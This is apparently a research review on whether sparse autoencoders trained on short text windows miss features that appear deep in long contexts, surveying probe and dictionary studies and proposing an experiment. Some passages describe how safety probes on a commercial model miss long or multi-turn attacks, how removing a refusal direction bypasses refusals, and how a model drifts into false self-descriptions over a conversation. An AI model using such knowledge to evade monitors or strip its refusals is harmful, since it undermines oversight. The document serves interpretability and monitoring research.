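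Keeping only some positions, as described earlier for long windows, would also work here. With 1,024 random positions from each transcript, a buffer of a million activations would hold about 980 transcripts, and the model would process 195 tokens for every activation kept. Reusing activations would reduce the processing needed. If 40 million unique activations were enough, as for the 32,000-latent dictionary on web text, they would come from about 39,000 transcripts and require the model to process 7.8 billion tokens. That is close to the eight billion tokens Lieberum and colleagues used for most of their dictionaries, but each token takes several times as much compute at the end of a long transcript as in a short window.

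However, the 40 million figure might not carry over, because Koriagin and colleagues measured it on web text, which comes from far more varied sources than a collection of transcripts from agents doing similar jobs. If 39,000 transcripts covered only a few hundred kinds of task, a dictionary could reconstruct them well and still have no latent for something that happens in a kind of task missing from the collection.

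## Features that appear only deep in a context

Collecting long transcripts is worth the extra processing only if a model's activations late in a text contain features that short texts don't produce. An agent that has worked for hours might represent that it is repeating itself, or that a file contradicts something it read much earlier. The first 100 tokens of a web page are unlikely to produce either state. But features can appear late for several reasons, and short windows leave out only some of these features.

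### A definition

Let ρ(N) be the share of activations from N-token windows in which a feature is active, and let ρ(use) be the same share for the text that the model processes in practice. The feature is deep-context relative to a sample of N-token windows if ρ(N) is zero or close to it and ρ(use) is large enough to matter.

For example, a feature might be active on one token in 1,000 in the second half of an agent's 200,000-token transcripts and never in the first half, so ρ(use) is one in 2,000. If the same feature is active on one token in 100 million in 1,024-token windows of web text, four billion activations from those windows would contain about 40 examples of it. Four billion activations from the transcripts would contain about two million.

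This definition depends on the text as well as the window length, so adding the right short texts to the sample could stop a feature from being deep-context. Under a stricter definition that doesn't depend on the sample, a feature is strictly deep-context relative to N if no possible text of N tokens or fewer activates it. Only windows longer than N tokens can contain activations of such a feature.

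Both definitions are about the language model's features, not a dictionary's latents, so testing them requires another way to detect a feature. Researchers often use a linear probe, a small classifier that scores an activation with a weighted sum of its numbers. They train it on examples labelled for a property, and its weights give a direction for that property.

### Four cases

| Case | When the feature is active | Example | A test for it |
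|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Far from the start, whatever the text | "More than 50,000 tokens in" | Replace all earlier text with unrelated text of the same length; the feature stays |
| Distant text | After a particular passage far back | A claim that contradicts one made 30,000 tokens earlier | Change only that passage; the feature disappears |
| Changing direction | Early and late, but along different directions | A direction that marks true statements early on and false ones later | Train a probe on early tokens and apply it to late ones; it fails |
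| More common late | After a nearby trigger that seldom occurs early | A finished task, a repeated command | Run the model on only the last few hundred tokens; the feature stays |

The clearest absolute-position features are GPT-2's position vectors. The vector for position 900 can't occur in a 128-token window, whatever the text, so it appears only deep in a context. The latents that Sun and colleagues found for distance from the start of the input are weaker candidates, because the study used windows of at most 1,024 tokens.

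A few hundred tokens from the end of a transcript would be enough to activate a feature that is merely more common late in a context. Researchers miss such a feature when they truncate documents or choose text in which it seldom occurs.

If the direction that represents a property changes as the context gets longer, a sample of short windows contains the property only in its early form. A latent trained on that sample might not activate on the late form, or it might activate on the wrong statements, which would be harder to notice.

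### Hard examples

A contradiction with a claim 30,000 tokens back depends on distant text, but two nearby sentences can also contradict each other. If the model represents both contradictions along the same direction, short windows contain plenty of examples of the feature, and only the distant occurrence needs a long context. The feature is strictly deep only if the model represents distant contradictions differently from nearby ones.

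Task completion works the same way. An agent may finish its task after 150,000 tokens, but answering a question about the capital of France also completes a task. A researcher could check whether the two share a direction by training a probe on short exchanges and testing it on long ones.

Text in a short prompt can also suggest that the context is long. For example, agent software might insert a notice that 195,000 of 200,000 tokens have been used. If the model has a feature for being nearly out of room, this notice may activate it at position 50. Without the notice, the feature would respond to absolute position and activate only at position 195,000.

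Some content can't fit into a short prompt. Suppose a model has to learn a map of 100 places, arranged in a 10 × 10 grid, from a list of the places someone visits while walking between neighbouring places. The grid has 180 connections, so the list needs at least 181 entries to show all of them. A feature that requires the complete map therefore can't appear in a 128-token context. A large codebase or a long negotiation may produce similar features, since the relevant facts take thousands of tokens to state.

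When a feature strengthens gradually over a context, the point at which it appears depends on the threshold for counting it as active. If its strength rises from 0.1 after 100 tokens to 1 after 5,000, the model represents it almost from the beginning, but a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 activates only late. Any claim that a feature is deep-context should therefore state the threshold used.

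### Activations spread over more directions

*Priors in Time* provides the broadest evidence that activations change along a text. It took passages from the Pile, ran them through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared the activations at the same position across many passages. To estimate how many directions those activations use, it scales each one to length 1 and calculates

d = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

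where each λ is the share of the total squared length along one principal direction. If k directions have equal shares, d equals k. If a single direction has nearly everything, d is close to 1.

In both models, d rose steadily with position. Shuffling the activations within each passage, which removes any link between position and content, made d nearly constant across positions.

The rise can happen without any feature that exists only late in a context. Dooms and Wilhelm's argument about repeated phrases implies that there are few possible short prefixes, so early activations have less room to vary. A constant offset can also affect d, because the calculation doesn't subtract the mean. If the offset accounts for 50% of the squared length, d can't exceed 4. If its share falls to 40%, the limit rises to 6.25, even if the model uses no new directions. The derivation also assumes that feature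 directions stay fixed while their strengths vary, so it isn't designed to detect a changing direction.

*Priors in Time* also projects each activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. The previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance, far more than the roughly 12% of a random vector that 500 random directions would capture in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space. This overlap is consistent with both features that depend on distant text and features that become more common late in a context, but the measurement can't distinguish them. 500 tokens is also a short distance compared with 30,000.

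### Words that take on a new meaning

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the map example in their paper *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"). They placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a hidden grid, generated a random walk between neighbouring words, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list. To continue the list correctly, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word.

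They averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens, then measured how well the averages matched the grid with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = sum over connected words i and j of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Suppose the hidden structure is the line apple–car–bird, and the activations have just one coordinate. If apple is at 0, car at 5 and bird at 1, the energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If they move to 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. Giving every word the same activation would make the energy zero without representing the grid, so Park and colleagues repeated the measurement on standardised activations, which rule this out. The curves were noisier but had a similar shape.

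The energy fell as the list grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. In an experiment with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were at almost opposite points of the ring.

The new arrangement also affects predictions. When Park and colleagues changed the last word's activation along its first three principal components to match another word's, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 77% of the time for a ring and 68% for a grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. The components don't explain everything, since the rate for a hexagonal pattern was only 42%, compared with 7% without the change.

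Larger grids needed more context before accuracy began to rise quickly, and the length needed grew as a power of the grid's size, as one would expect if the model must collect enough connections before it can represent the whole grid. This is the best evidence here that the content of a text can set a minimum depth for a representation. The depths are modest, however. In *Priors in Time*, a 500-token walk was enough to reveal a 3 × 3 grid in Gemma-2-2B's activations. A window of 64 or 128 tokens might be too short for such grids, while a 1,024-token window would be long enough for the small ones.

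The result mostly supports the changing-direction case, because the activation for "apple" moves while the word stays the same. But one variant, in which Park and colleagues used the days of the week in a scrambled order, fits the distant-text case better. The first two principal components kept the normal weekly ring, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model had kept its old representation and added one built from earlier text.

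*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task with Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and with OLMo-2-13B. The activations generally matched the hidden structure better as the context grew, but for some combinations of model and structure the match appeared early and then got worse. Samples drawn only from the ends of long contexts could miss such a structure.

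All these experiments used artificial word lists. They show that models can reorganise their activations in response to context, but not how often this happens in ordinary documents.

### Truth and falsehood over a conversation

Conversations are a more natural test. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A linear probe trained on generic questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, learned to tell true answers from false ones. They summarised its performance with a margin:

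margin = sum over questions of [score of the true answer − score of the false answer]

A positive margin means the probe ranks true answers higher. If the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2, that question adds 5. If the scores change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 because the probe now ranks the false answer higher.

The first test used a prompt of about 75 words in which the user declares "opposite day" and the assistant answers two questions wrongly. After these three exchanges, the margin for new generic questions was negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was likely to give, which would match the truth only because models normally answer truthfully. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained it with opposite-day examples included, so it had to find a direction that worked in both settings.

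They then replayed two conversations. One was a published exchange with another model about whether it was conscious. In the other, the assistant describes the powers of chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. The retrained probe still ranked generic answers roughly as before, but its margin for questions about the topic of each conversation became negative. The model's own answers changed too:

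| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | — |
| Chakras | 77.8% | — | 0% |

The model scored 0% on the chakra questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Its wrong answers are consistent with the role in the conversation.

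This is the strongest evidence for changing directions, but the probe's direction had not rotated for everything, since at the same point in the conversation it still separated true from false for general facts. The direction may be unchanged, with the model placing particular statements on its other side because the assistant it is portraying would assert them. Someone monitoring the model would be misled either way, but a rotated direction would require new latents, while an unchanged direction with new contents would require reinterpreting existing ones.

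A steering experiment makes a change of function more plausible. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, at the token before the answer, that pushed the model towards "yes" when they added it in an empty context. Adding it after the chakras conversation pushed the model towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation the effect was roughly the same as in the empty context.

Several results suggest that the cause is the assistant's role and not the length of the text:

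- When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker.
- After one extra exchange in which the assistant criticised its earlier replies, the margin on chakra questions moved much of the way back, though it stayed below zero.
- Science-fiction stories changed the margins far less than conversations did, even when the story was about a language model becoming conscious.

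A short prompt that assigned the same role might therefore produce the same state, as the opposite-day prompt did for the first probe. If so, the feature doesn't appear only deep in a context, and short windows could contain it if the training text included such prompts. Lampinen and colleagues measure length in exchanges, not tokens, so their results don't show how many tokens into a context the change begins.

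The effect may be stronger in larger models. It was weaker at 12 billion parameters and barely present at 4 billion, though that may be because the smallest model processes context less well. The tests covered few conversations, and asking a question may change the model's state. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the harder questions too poorly for the other tests.

### Probes on inputs of nearly a million tokens

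Google DeepMind has tested probes on much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. For the long tests, they surrounded requests with public code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and they built the long attacks similarly.

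| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention, highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, long prompts added to training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The model probably does not represent attacks differently in long contexts, although the first two rows might suggest that it does. The third row shows an attention probe, which was also trained only on short prompts and still found nearly all the long attacks. This kind of probe learns which tokens should count most in its average.

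Averaging explains the failure better. Suppose each token of a 500-token attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a 1,000-token prompt the average is 4.5, which clearly indicates an attack. In a 900,000-token prompt the average is −0.99, almost the same as for harmless code, even though the attack tokens still score 10.

Taking the highest score creates the opposite problem, because longer prompts have more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold by accident, a harmless 1,000-token prompt raises a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59%. One probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens raised false alarms on 1.9% of short harmless prompts and 44% of long ones. The number of tokens alone could produce an increase of this size, though changes in the activations could also have contributed.

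The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that directions generally change deeper in the context. At least for cyberattacks, a direction learned from short prompts still works in prompts hundreds of times as long. The experiment has little bearing on the other three cases. The harmful request is a self-contained passage, so detecting it doesn't depend on distant text, and the researchers didn't look for features of position or completion.

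Kramár and colleagues come closest to a distant-text feature with a set of conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns. The probe with the 10-token window missed 26% of these, although its training data included similar conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% when asked to classify the same text. The information was therefore available in the conversations, but the probe may have missed it because the activations in the chosen layer didn't contain it or because no 10-token window contained enough of it. Testing for dependence on distant text would require editing an early turn and checking whether the activations at the last turn change.

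None of these experiments covered an agent working through a long task, so they don't show whether a model represents a loop, an abandoned plan or a finished job differently after 150,000 tokens than in a short exchange.

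## Whether short-window sampling loses deep-context features

The claim that short training windows systematically lose deep-context features depends on four premises:

1. Language models have features that become active only after many tokens of context.
2. A sample from short windows contains few or no activations of those features.
3. Training forms no latent for a feature that is missing from the sample or very rare in it.
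4. The latents that do form don't represent the missing features well enough to make up for the loss.

The claim holds only if all four are true. The second is mostly arithmetic. The third has good experimental support, although the experiments varied the topic of the text but not its length. The fourth is the least tested, and the claim depends on it in most cases, because a dictionary loses little if the latents it learned from short text also work late in a long one.

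### Whether the features exist where dictionaries are trained

The evidence that models have deep-context features comes mainly from artificial word lists and GPT-2's position vectors. It is also unclear whether these features appear in the middle layers, where researchers often train dictionaries. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) measured how sparse a model's activations are on LongReason, a set of reasoning tasks with adjustable context length. An activation vector is sparse, roughly, if a few of its numbers account for most of its size. As the input grew longer, the final layer's activations became sparser, while those in the intermediate layers stayed fairly stable. If the middle layers hardly change with length, a dictionary trained there on short windows may not miss any features.

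However, stable sparsity is weak evidence for that conclusion. A feature active on one token in 1,000 would barely affect the average, and a feature that replaced another of the same size wouldn't affect it at all. *Priors in Time* took a more relevant measurement and found that activations spread over more directions as the text went on. The middle layers may still contain few strictly deep features, but sparsity measurements can't show whether they do.

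### How many activations a sample contains

The expected number of activations of a deep-context feature in a training sample is

N × s × r

where N is the number of sampled activations, s is the share that comes from deep positions, and r is the share of those deep activations in which the feature is active. Suppose a position counts as deep if the model has processed at least 1,024 tokens of the same text before it. With 8 billion sampled activations, 1% of them from deep positions, and a feature active on one in 1,000 of those, the sample contains

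8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 80,000

activations of the feature. If the researchers truncate every document at 1,024 tokens, s is zero and so is the result. Doubling the training budget would double the 80,000 but leave the zero unchanged.

Splitting the documents into 1,024-token chunks also makes s zero, but a feature that depends on a nearby trigger can still appear. If the trigger comes 200 tokens before the feature becomes active, about 20% of the tokens in a chunk are too close to its start for the trigger to be in the same chunk. Roughly 64,000 of the 80,000 activations would remain, compared with none for 64-token chunks.

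Even 80,000 activations may come from only a few texts. The 80 million deep activations in the example would fill about 400 agent transcripts of 200,000 tokens. If the feature occurs in one transcript in 20, all 80,000 activations come from about 20 transcripts, and the resulting latent might respond to something else those transcripts have in common.

The main objection to the second premise is that the right short text can sometimes produce the same state as a long one. For example, a prompt can assign the assistant a role that it would otherwise take on over a long conversation, or include a statement that the context is nearly full. The objection holds for features that such prompts can activate, but only if the sample includes those prompts, and ordinary web pages rarely contain them. The premise is therefore certain only for strictly deep features. For other features, whether it holds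 depends on which texts the researchers chose.

### What happens to rare features

Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts had latents in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they ran a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all.

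They then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 concepts from each category. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that appeared rarely or not at all had none. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens.

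This rule can be used to estimate how large a dictionary must be to form a latent for the example feature. The table keeps the total at the same 8 billion activations and varies the share from deep positions.

| Share from deep positions | Activations of the feature | Frequency in the sample | Live latents needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (truncated at 1,024 tokens) | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
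| 0.1% | 8,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| 10% | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 10,000 |

At a 1% share, a dictionary with 16,400 latents (the smaller size in the Gemma 2 suite) would probably have no latent for the feature, despite the 80,000 examples. So longer windows alone may not be enough if most of the sample still comes from short documents.

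The estimates are rough. Templeton and colleagues counted mentions by searching for a word, but a latent for a city can be active on many tokens around each mention. They also derived their rule from things with one-word names, and a state such as "this contradicts an earlier file" has no such name.

There is a more serious problem with using this result to support the third premise. The dictionaries' training text was very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The model may never have formed a clear feature for a rarely mentioned element, leaving the dictionary nothing to find. Templeton and colleagues note that they can't separate the two explanations.

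### The missing refusal latent

Changing only the dictionary's training text while keeping the language model fixed can separate them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small instruction-tuned model. They trained one dictionary on web text from the Pile and another on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They also put the web text into the model's chat format, as if a user had sent it, so both samples contained chat markers.

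Kissane and colleagues used the two dictionaries to look for the refusal direction, which earlier research had found by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes a model much less likely to refuse. They calculated it from 64 pairs of requests, using activations at the last token before the reply.

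The dictionary trained on conversations had a latent that was active on the chat markers at the end of harmful requests. In a test with 100 harmful requests, removing that latent's direction from the model bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the web-text dictionary was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared, and it was less effective. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to approximate the refusal direction more closely than a single latent from the chat dictionary did.

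On the usual reconstruction scores, the two dictionaries differed only modestly. On conversations, the web-text dictionary explained 75% of the variance with 75 latents active on average, and the chat dictionary explained 81% with 57. A user of the web-text dictionary might reasonably have accepted the gap of six percentage points without suspecting that such an important feature had no latent of its own.

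Kissane and colleagues tested one small model with ReLU dictionaries, and they trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text. Chance differences between training runs could therefore have affected the result, but the pattern appeared more than once. A dictionary trained only on users' requests, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text one. So did a dictionary trained on conversations run through the base model, even though the web-text dictionary was trained on activations from the chat model itself.

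This is the best evidence for the third premise. The chat model had the refusal direction in both cases, so the difference came from the sample. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are rare in web text while other text about harm is common, so a dictionary of this size does better by using its latents for other features.

### From subject matter to position

The result partly carries over to position, because training doesn't use a vector's original position. If no vector in the sample contains a feature, the gradient is the same whether the sample left out the relevant subject or the relevant depth. Truncation leaves out more than the web-text sample did, because the web text presumably included a few harmful requests, while a truncated sample contains no deep-context activations.

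The refusal experiment also carries over less well to deep-context features because nobody has an equivalent known direction for "the agent is repeating itself after 150,000 tokens". Researchers already knew that refusal had a single direction that affects the model's behaviour, so they could check whether a dictionary had found it. The experiment shows what happens if such a direction exists and the sample lacks it, but it gives no reason to think that many such directions exist.

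The only direct evidence about position comes from the layer-0 dictionary for GPT-2 small that fails beyond its 128-token training window. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* attributes the failure to a lack of latents for later positions, so position alone can leave a dictionary without latents it needs. But Llama, Gemma and Qwen have no position vectors like GPT-2's. He and colleagues measured a much smaller deterioration for Llama, which suggests that in such models, activations beyond the training window differ far less from those the dictionary was trained on.

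### Whether the same directions appear in short text

Templeton and colleagues also have the best evidence against the fourth premise. They trained their dictionaries on text alone, but the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was also active on pictures of the bridge, because the model represents the bridge along the same direction in words and in pictures. If the model also reuses directions between the start and the end of a long text, latents from short windows will work at any depth. The Gemini probes trained to detect cyberattacks in short prompts also detected them in prompts of 900,000 tokens, which is further evidence against the premise.

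Short windows can even produce latents related to position in the text. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on 64-token windows, and the same two latents were always the most frequently active. One was active on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of the window, and the other on about 35%, increasingly towards the beginning. So a dictionary can learn a latent for "later in the text" without seeing any long text. However, "later" here means around position 60, and the dictionary can't learn from this sample to treat position 50,000 differently.

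An existing latent that is active late in a text may also be active for the wrong reason. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) applied a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, unchanged, to activations from nearby layers. At layer 8, one latent was active on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never after that. At layer 6, it was active on all of those early tokens. Another latent was active on 9% to 22% of tokens beyond position 40 at layer 8, and on 99% to 100% of them at layer 4. The tokens were the same at each layer, so the difference must come from the change in activations.

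Changing layers is a large shift. The fraction of variance unexplained was 0.14 at layer 8 but 0.47 at layer 6 and 0.77 at layer 4, whereas He and colleagues found that squared error was only 12% higher at the end of an 8,192-token text. The experiment still gives a reason to check what a latent responds to before counting it as coverage, because a latent that is active on every late token doesn't show which of those tokens are special.

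### Information in the error or spread over several latents

A feature without a latent of its own can still leave a trace in the dictionary's output, or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* provides some evidence about that remaining part. For ordinary dictionaries on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, it tested whether latents that were active earlier in a text could help reconstruct a later activation. The corrected reconstruction was

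x̂ₜ + D(w ⊙ zₜ₋τ)

where x̂ₜ is the dictionary's ordinary output at token t, zₜ₋τ holds the latents' activations τ tokens earlier, and w gives each latent a fitted weight. In natural documents, this correction removed some of the error. When the earlier activations came from text assembled out of unrelated sentences, it removed none.

Most of the weights were positive at a distance of one token. So after a latent switches off, the model's activation often still contains a weaker signal along that latent's direction, which the encoder sets to zero. The dictionary already has the right latent in these cases, and a more sensitive encoder might recover the signal without new training text. But the benefit shrank as the distance grew, so it may be very small for something the model read 30,000 tokens earlier.

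The paper also trained dictionaries on sequences of 256 tokens that carry each latent's activation forward from token to token, with a decay rate learned for each latent. It used them to look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads. The latents that decayed most slowly kept the injection detectable over long contexts, and adding a direction learned at the injection still changed a monitoring model's judgement later on. A dictionary trained on short windows can therefore be useful on long transcripts, but the language model itself may not still represent the injection at the later tokens, since the dictionary carries the signal forward. An injection is also a short passage, so short windows could contain similar ones.

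A feature may also be spread over several latents. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary without a latent for New York City could still identify it by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State. The refusal direction was spread more widely, over more than 32 latents, and the dictionary also reconstructed it less accurately.

Whether splitting a feature across latents counts as a loss depends on what the dictionary is for. Someone with labelled examples of refusals can train a classifier that combines 32 latents, so the split does little harm. Someone who wants to discover what the model represents has to read descriptions of single latents, and 32 descriptions of other things won't lead them to the feature. Deep-context features are mostly of interest for discovery, since nobody has a list of them. Showing that a combination of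 latents captures a feature therefore answers the concern about short windows mainly for features that are already known.

Researchers can measure the division with k-sparse probing, which *A is for Absorption* uses to study how dictionaries split concepts. They train a linear classifier for a property on only k latents. If one latent works almost as well as the full activation, the dictionary has captured the feature. If the classifier needs many latents, the feature is spread across them. If the classifier falls well short of one trained on the full activation even when it can use every latent, part of the information is in the reconstruction error.

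### Losses that have other causes

Even a clear failure on long text may not come from the training windows. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* gives an example from a very short reply, which wrongly says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95 (it is 88). A dictionary trained on the average activation over each turn of a conversation had active latents for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. Among the most active latents of a dictionary trained on single tokens, the researchers found ones for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the mistake.

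Both dictionaries were trained on the same conversations, and the reply is only a few dozen tokens long, so neither missing training text nor context depth explains the difference. The example was chosen for its clear contrast, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that dictionaries trained on single tokens can fail to capture properties of a whole passage, whatever its length. If such a dictionary has no latent for "this plan has failed" late in a transcript, longer training windows might not produce one.

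The tools people use to inspect latents can also fail to show a deep-context latent that did form. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, shows examples for each latent from a fixed collection of text. For one dictionary on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that collection is 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. A latent active only after 5,000 tokens would have no examples there and would look dead.

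### The closest existing experiment

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical dictionaries on short and long windows and compared the resulting latents. Li and colleagues compared limits of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, but they measured reconstruction error, and few of their conversations were long enough for the limit to matter.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* came closest to testing whether short windows lose deep-context features. It trained dictionaries with memory on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using windows of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens while keeping the number of latents at 16,384 and the number of tokens per training step about the same. It compared the persistence coefficient of each latent, which is the share of its value that carries over to the next token. The median rose only from 0.122 with 32-token windows to 0.151 with 512-token windows, and the 95th percentile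 rose from 0.394 to 0.502. The paper concludes that window length has only a marginal effect.

That conclusion concerns how long latents last. With a coefficient of 0.502, about 0.1% of a value remains after ten tokens, so at every window length at least 95% of the latents retained almost nothing from more than about ten tokens back. This leaves little for a longer window to change. The paper didn't check whether the same latents formed at each window length. A window of 512 tokens is also short, and larger models learned more persistent latents in a separate comparison, with the median coefficient rising from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B.

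### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would train dictionaries on the same documents, with the same number of activations, and change only the context the model has processed. Llama-3.1-8B would be a suitable model because nearly all its extreme activations occur at the BOS token when the input includes one. Researchers would start every window with a BOS token and discard only that token's activation. They would need about 195,000 documents of at least 32,768 tokens, from which they would draw three samples.

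| Sample | How the model processes each document | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Long | The first 32,768 tokens at once | 1,024 random positions |
| Chunked | The same tokens in separate windows of 1,024 | The same 1,024 positions |
| Truncated | Only the first 1,024 tokens | All positions |

Each sample would contain about 200 million activations. The long and chunked samples would use the same words from the same documents, so any difference between their dictionaries must come from the additional earlier text the model sees in the long windows. Differences between the chunked and truncated dictionaries would come mainly from which parts of the documents the samples cover. The model would process about 6.4 billion tokens for the long sample, fewer than Google DeepMind used for most of its Gemma 2 dictionaries, although each token takes somewhat more compute in a long window.

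A dictionary of 32,000 latents would be large enough for a first test. About 97% of the activations in the long sample would have at least 1,024 tokens before them, so a feature active on one in 1,000 of those would appear about 194,000 times. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature must be active on about one in 32,000 tokens to get a latent in a dictionary of this size, so this feature shouldn't be too rare.

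Comparing the dictionaries requires several training runs on each sample. By Delisle and Tan's matching standard, only 44% to 68% of latents recurred in another run on identical data. At a rate of 60%, about 12,800 of the 32,000 latents in a long-window dictionary would have no match in a second run on the same sample. Counting the long-window latents that have no match in the chunked dictionary would therefore not show that short windows lose features. The useful candidates for lost features are the latents that recur in most of the long-window runs and in none of the chunked ones.

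Some of the candidates might be finer versions of existing latents. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that larger dictionaries learned both latents similar to those in smaller dictionaries and entirely new ones. To tell which kind a candidate is, the researchers could add it to a chunked dictionary and check whether the dictionary's error on deep tokens falls. The error should change little if the dictionary already covers that direction.

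The next step would be to find where in a document each latent first becomes active. The researchers would process new documents in full and run every dictionary on the resulting activations. In a single document, a rare latent may first appear late by chance. A latent active on one token in 100,000 at every depth would often be absent from a whole 32,768-token document, and its first appearance could be anywhere. Over 10,000 documents, however, the first 1,024 positions contain about 10 million tokens, and the same latent would be active on about 100 of them. If a latent is never active in those positions but is often active later, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

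The researchers would then run the model on only the last 1,024 tokens before each activation, as in the earlier test for features that are merely more common late in the context. Chunking should have captured any latent that stays active with this shortened context.

The experiment also needs a feature known to be present, since a null result could otherwise mean that the method is too weak. One option is to insert pairs of statements 10,000 tokens apart into some of the documents, with the second contradicting the first in half of them and agreeing with it in the rest. A linear probe on the full activations would show whether Llama distinguishes the two cases. If it does, k-sparse probing would show how many latents each dictionary needs to do the same. The training data would need enough of these documents to give the long-window dictionary a fair chance of forming a latent for this distinction.

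If the long and chunked dictionaries matched each other as often as two runs on the same sample do, and both handled the inserted contradictions equally well, the claim of systematic loss would be false for this model up to 32,768 tokens. If only the truncated dictionary did worse, the cause would be the choice of text, and chunking would fix it. If latents that depend on distant text recurred only in the long-window runs, the loss would be real, and counting those latents would show whether it affects a few features or a substantial part of the dictionary.

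If the probe detected the contradictions but neither dictionary had a latent for them, the result would be ambiguous, because the cause could be that dictionaries trained on single tokens favour features of words over features of whole passages. Even a clear result would apply only to the first 32,768 tokens, about a sixth of a 200,000-token transcript.

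## Sampling turns, chunks or long transcripts instead

An ordinary sparse dictionary trains on activations from single tokens, one per example. If that makes it learn features of words more than features of passages, changing the training examples may help more than lengthening the context. Methods published in 2026 train on the average activation over a conversation turn or a passage, or on the activations from a run of consecutive tokens.

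These methods target slowly varying features, which differ from features that depend on distant text. The topic of a recipe page stays the same for hundreds of tokens, but the model can represent it by the second sentence. Recognizing a contradiction with something 30,000 tokens earlier does require distant text, but the model might represent that contradiction at only one token.

### Averaging over a turn

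A turn-averaged dictionary replaces the activations x₁, x₂, … of a turn T with their mean

x̄ = (1/|T|) × the sum over t in T of xₜ

and learns to reconstruct x̄. Averaging removes most of what is specific to single tokens. In a 500-token turn, a topic that contributes 2 to every activation also contributes 2 to the mean, while a word that contributes 10 at five tokens contributes only 0.1.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The sample contained 1.58 million turns, averaging about 170 tokens each, while the ordinary dictionary used 266 million tokens. At two bytes per number, the turns take up 11 GB and the tokens 1.9 TB. One training pass took about 1.5 hours on four GPUs. But the language model still has to process every token, and there are only about 48 different turns for each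 of the 32,768 latents.

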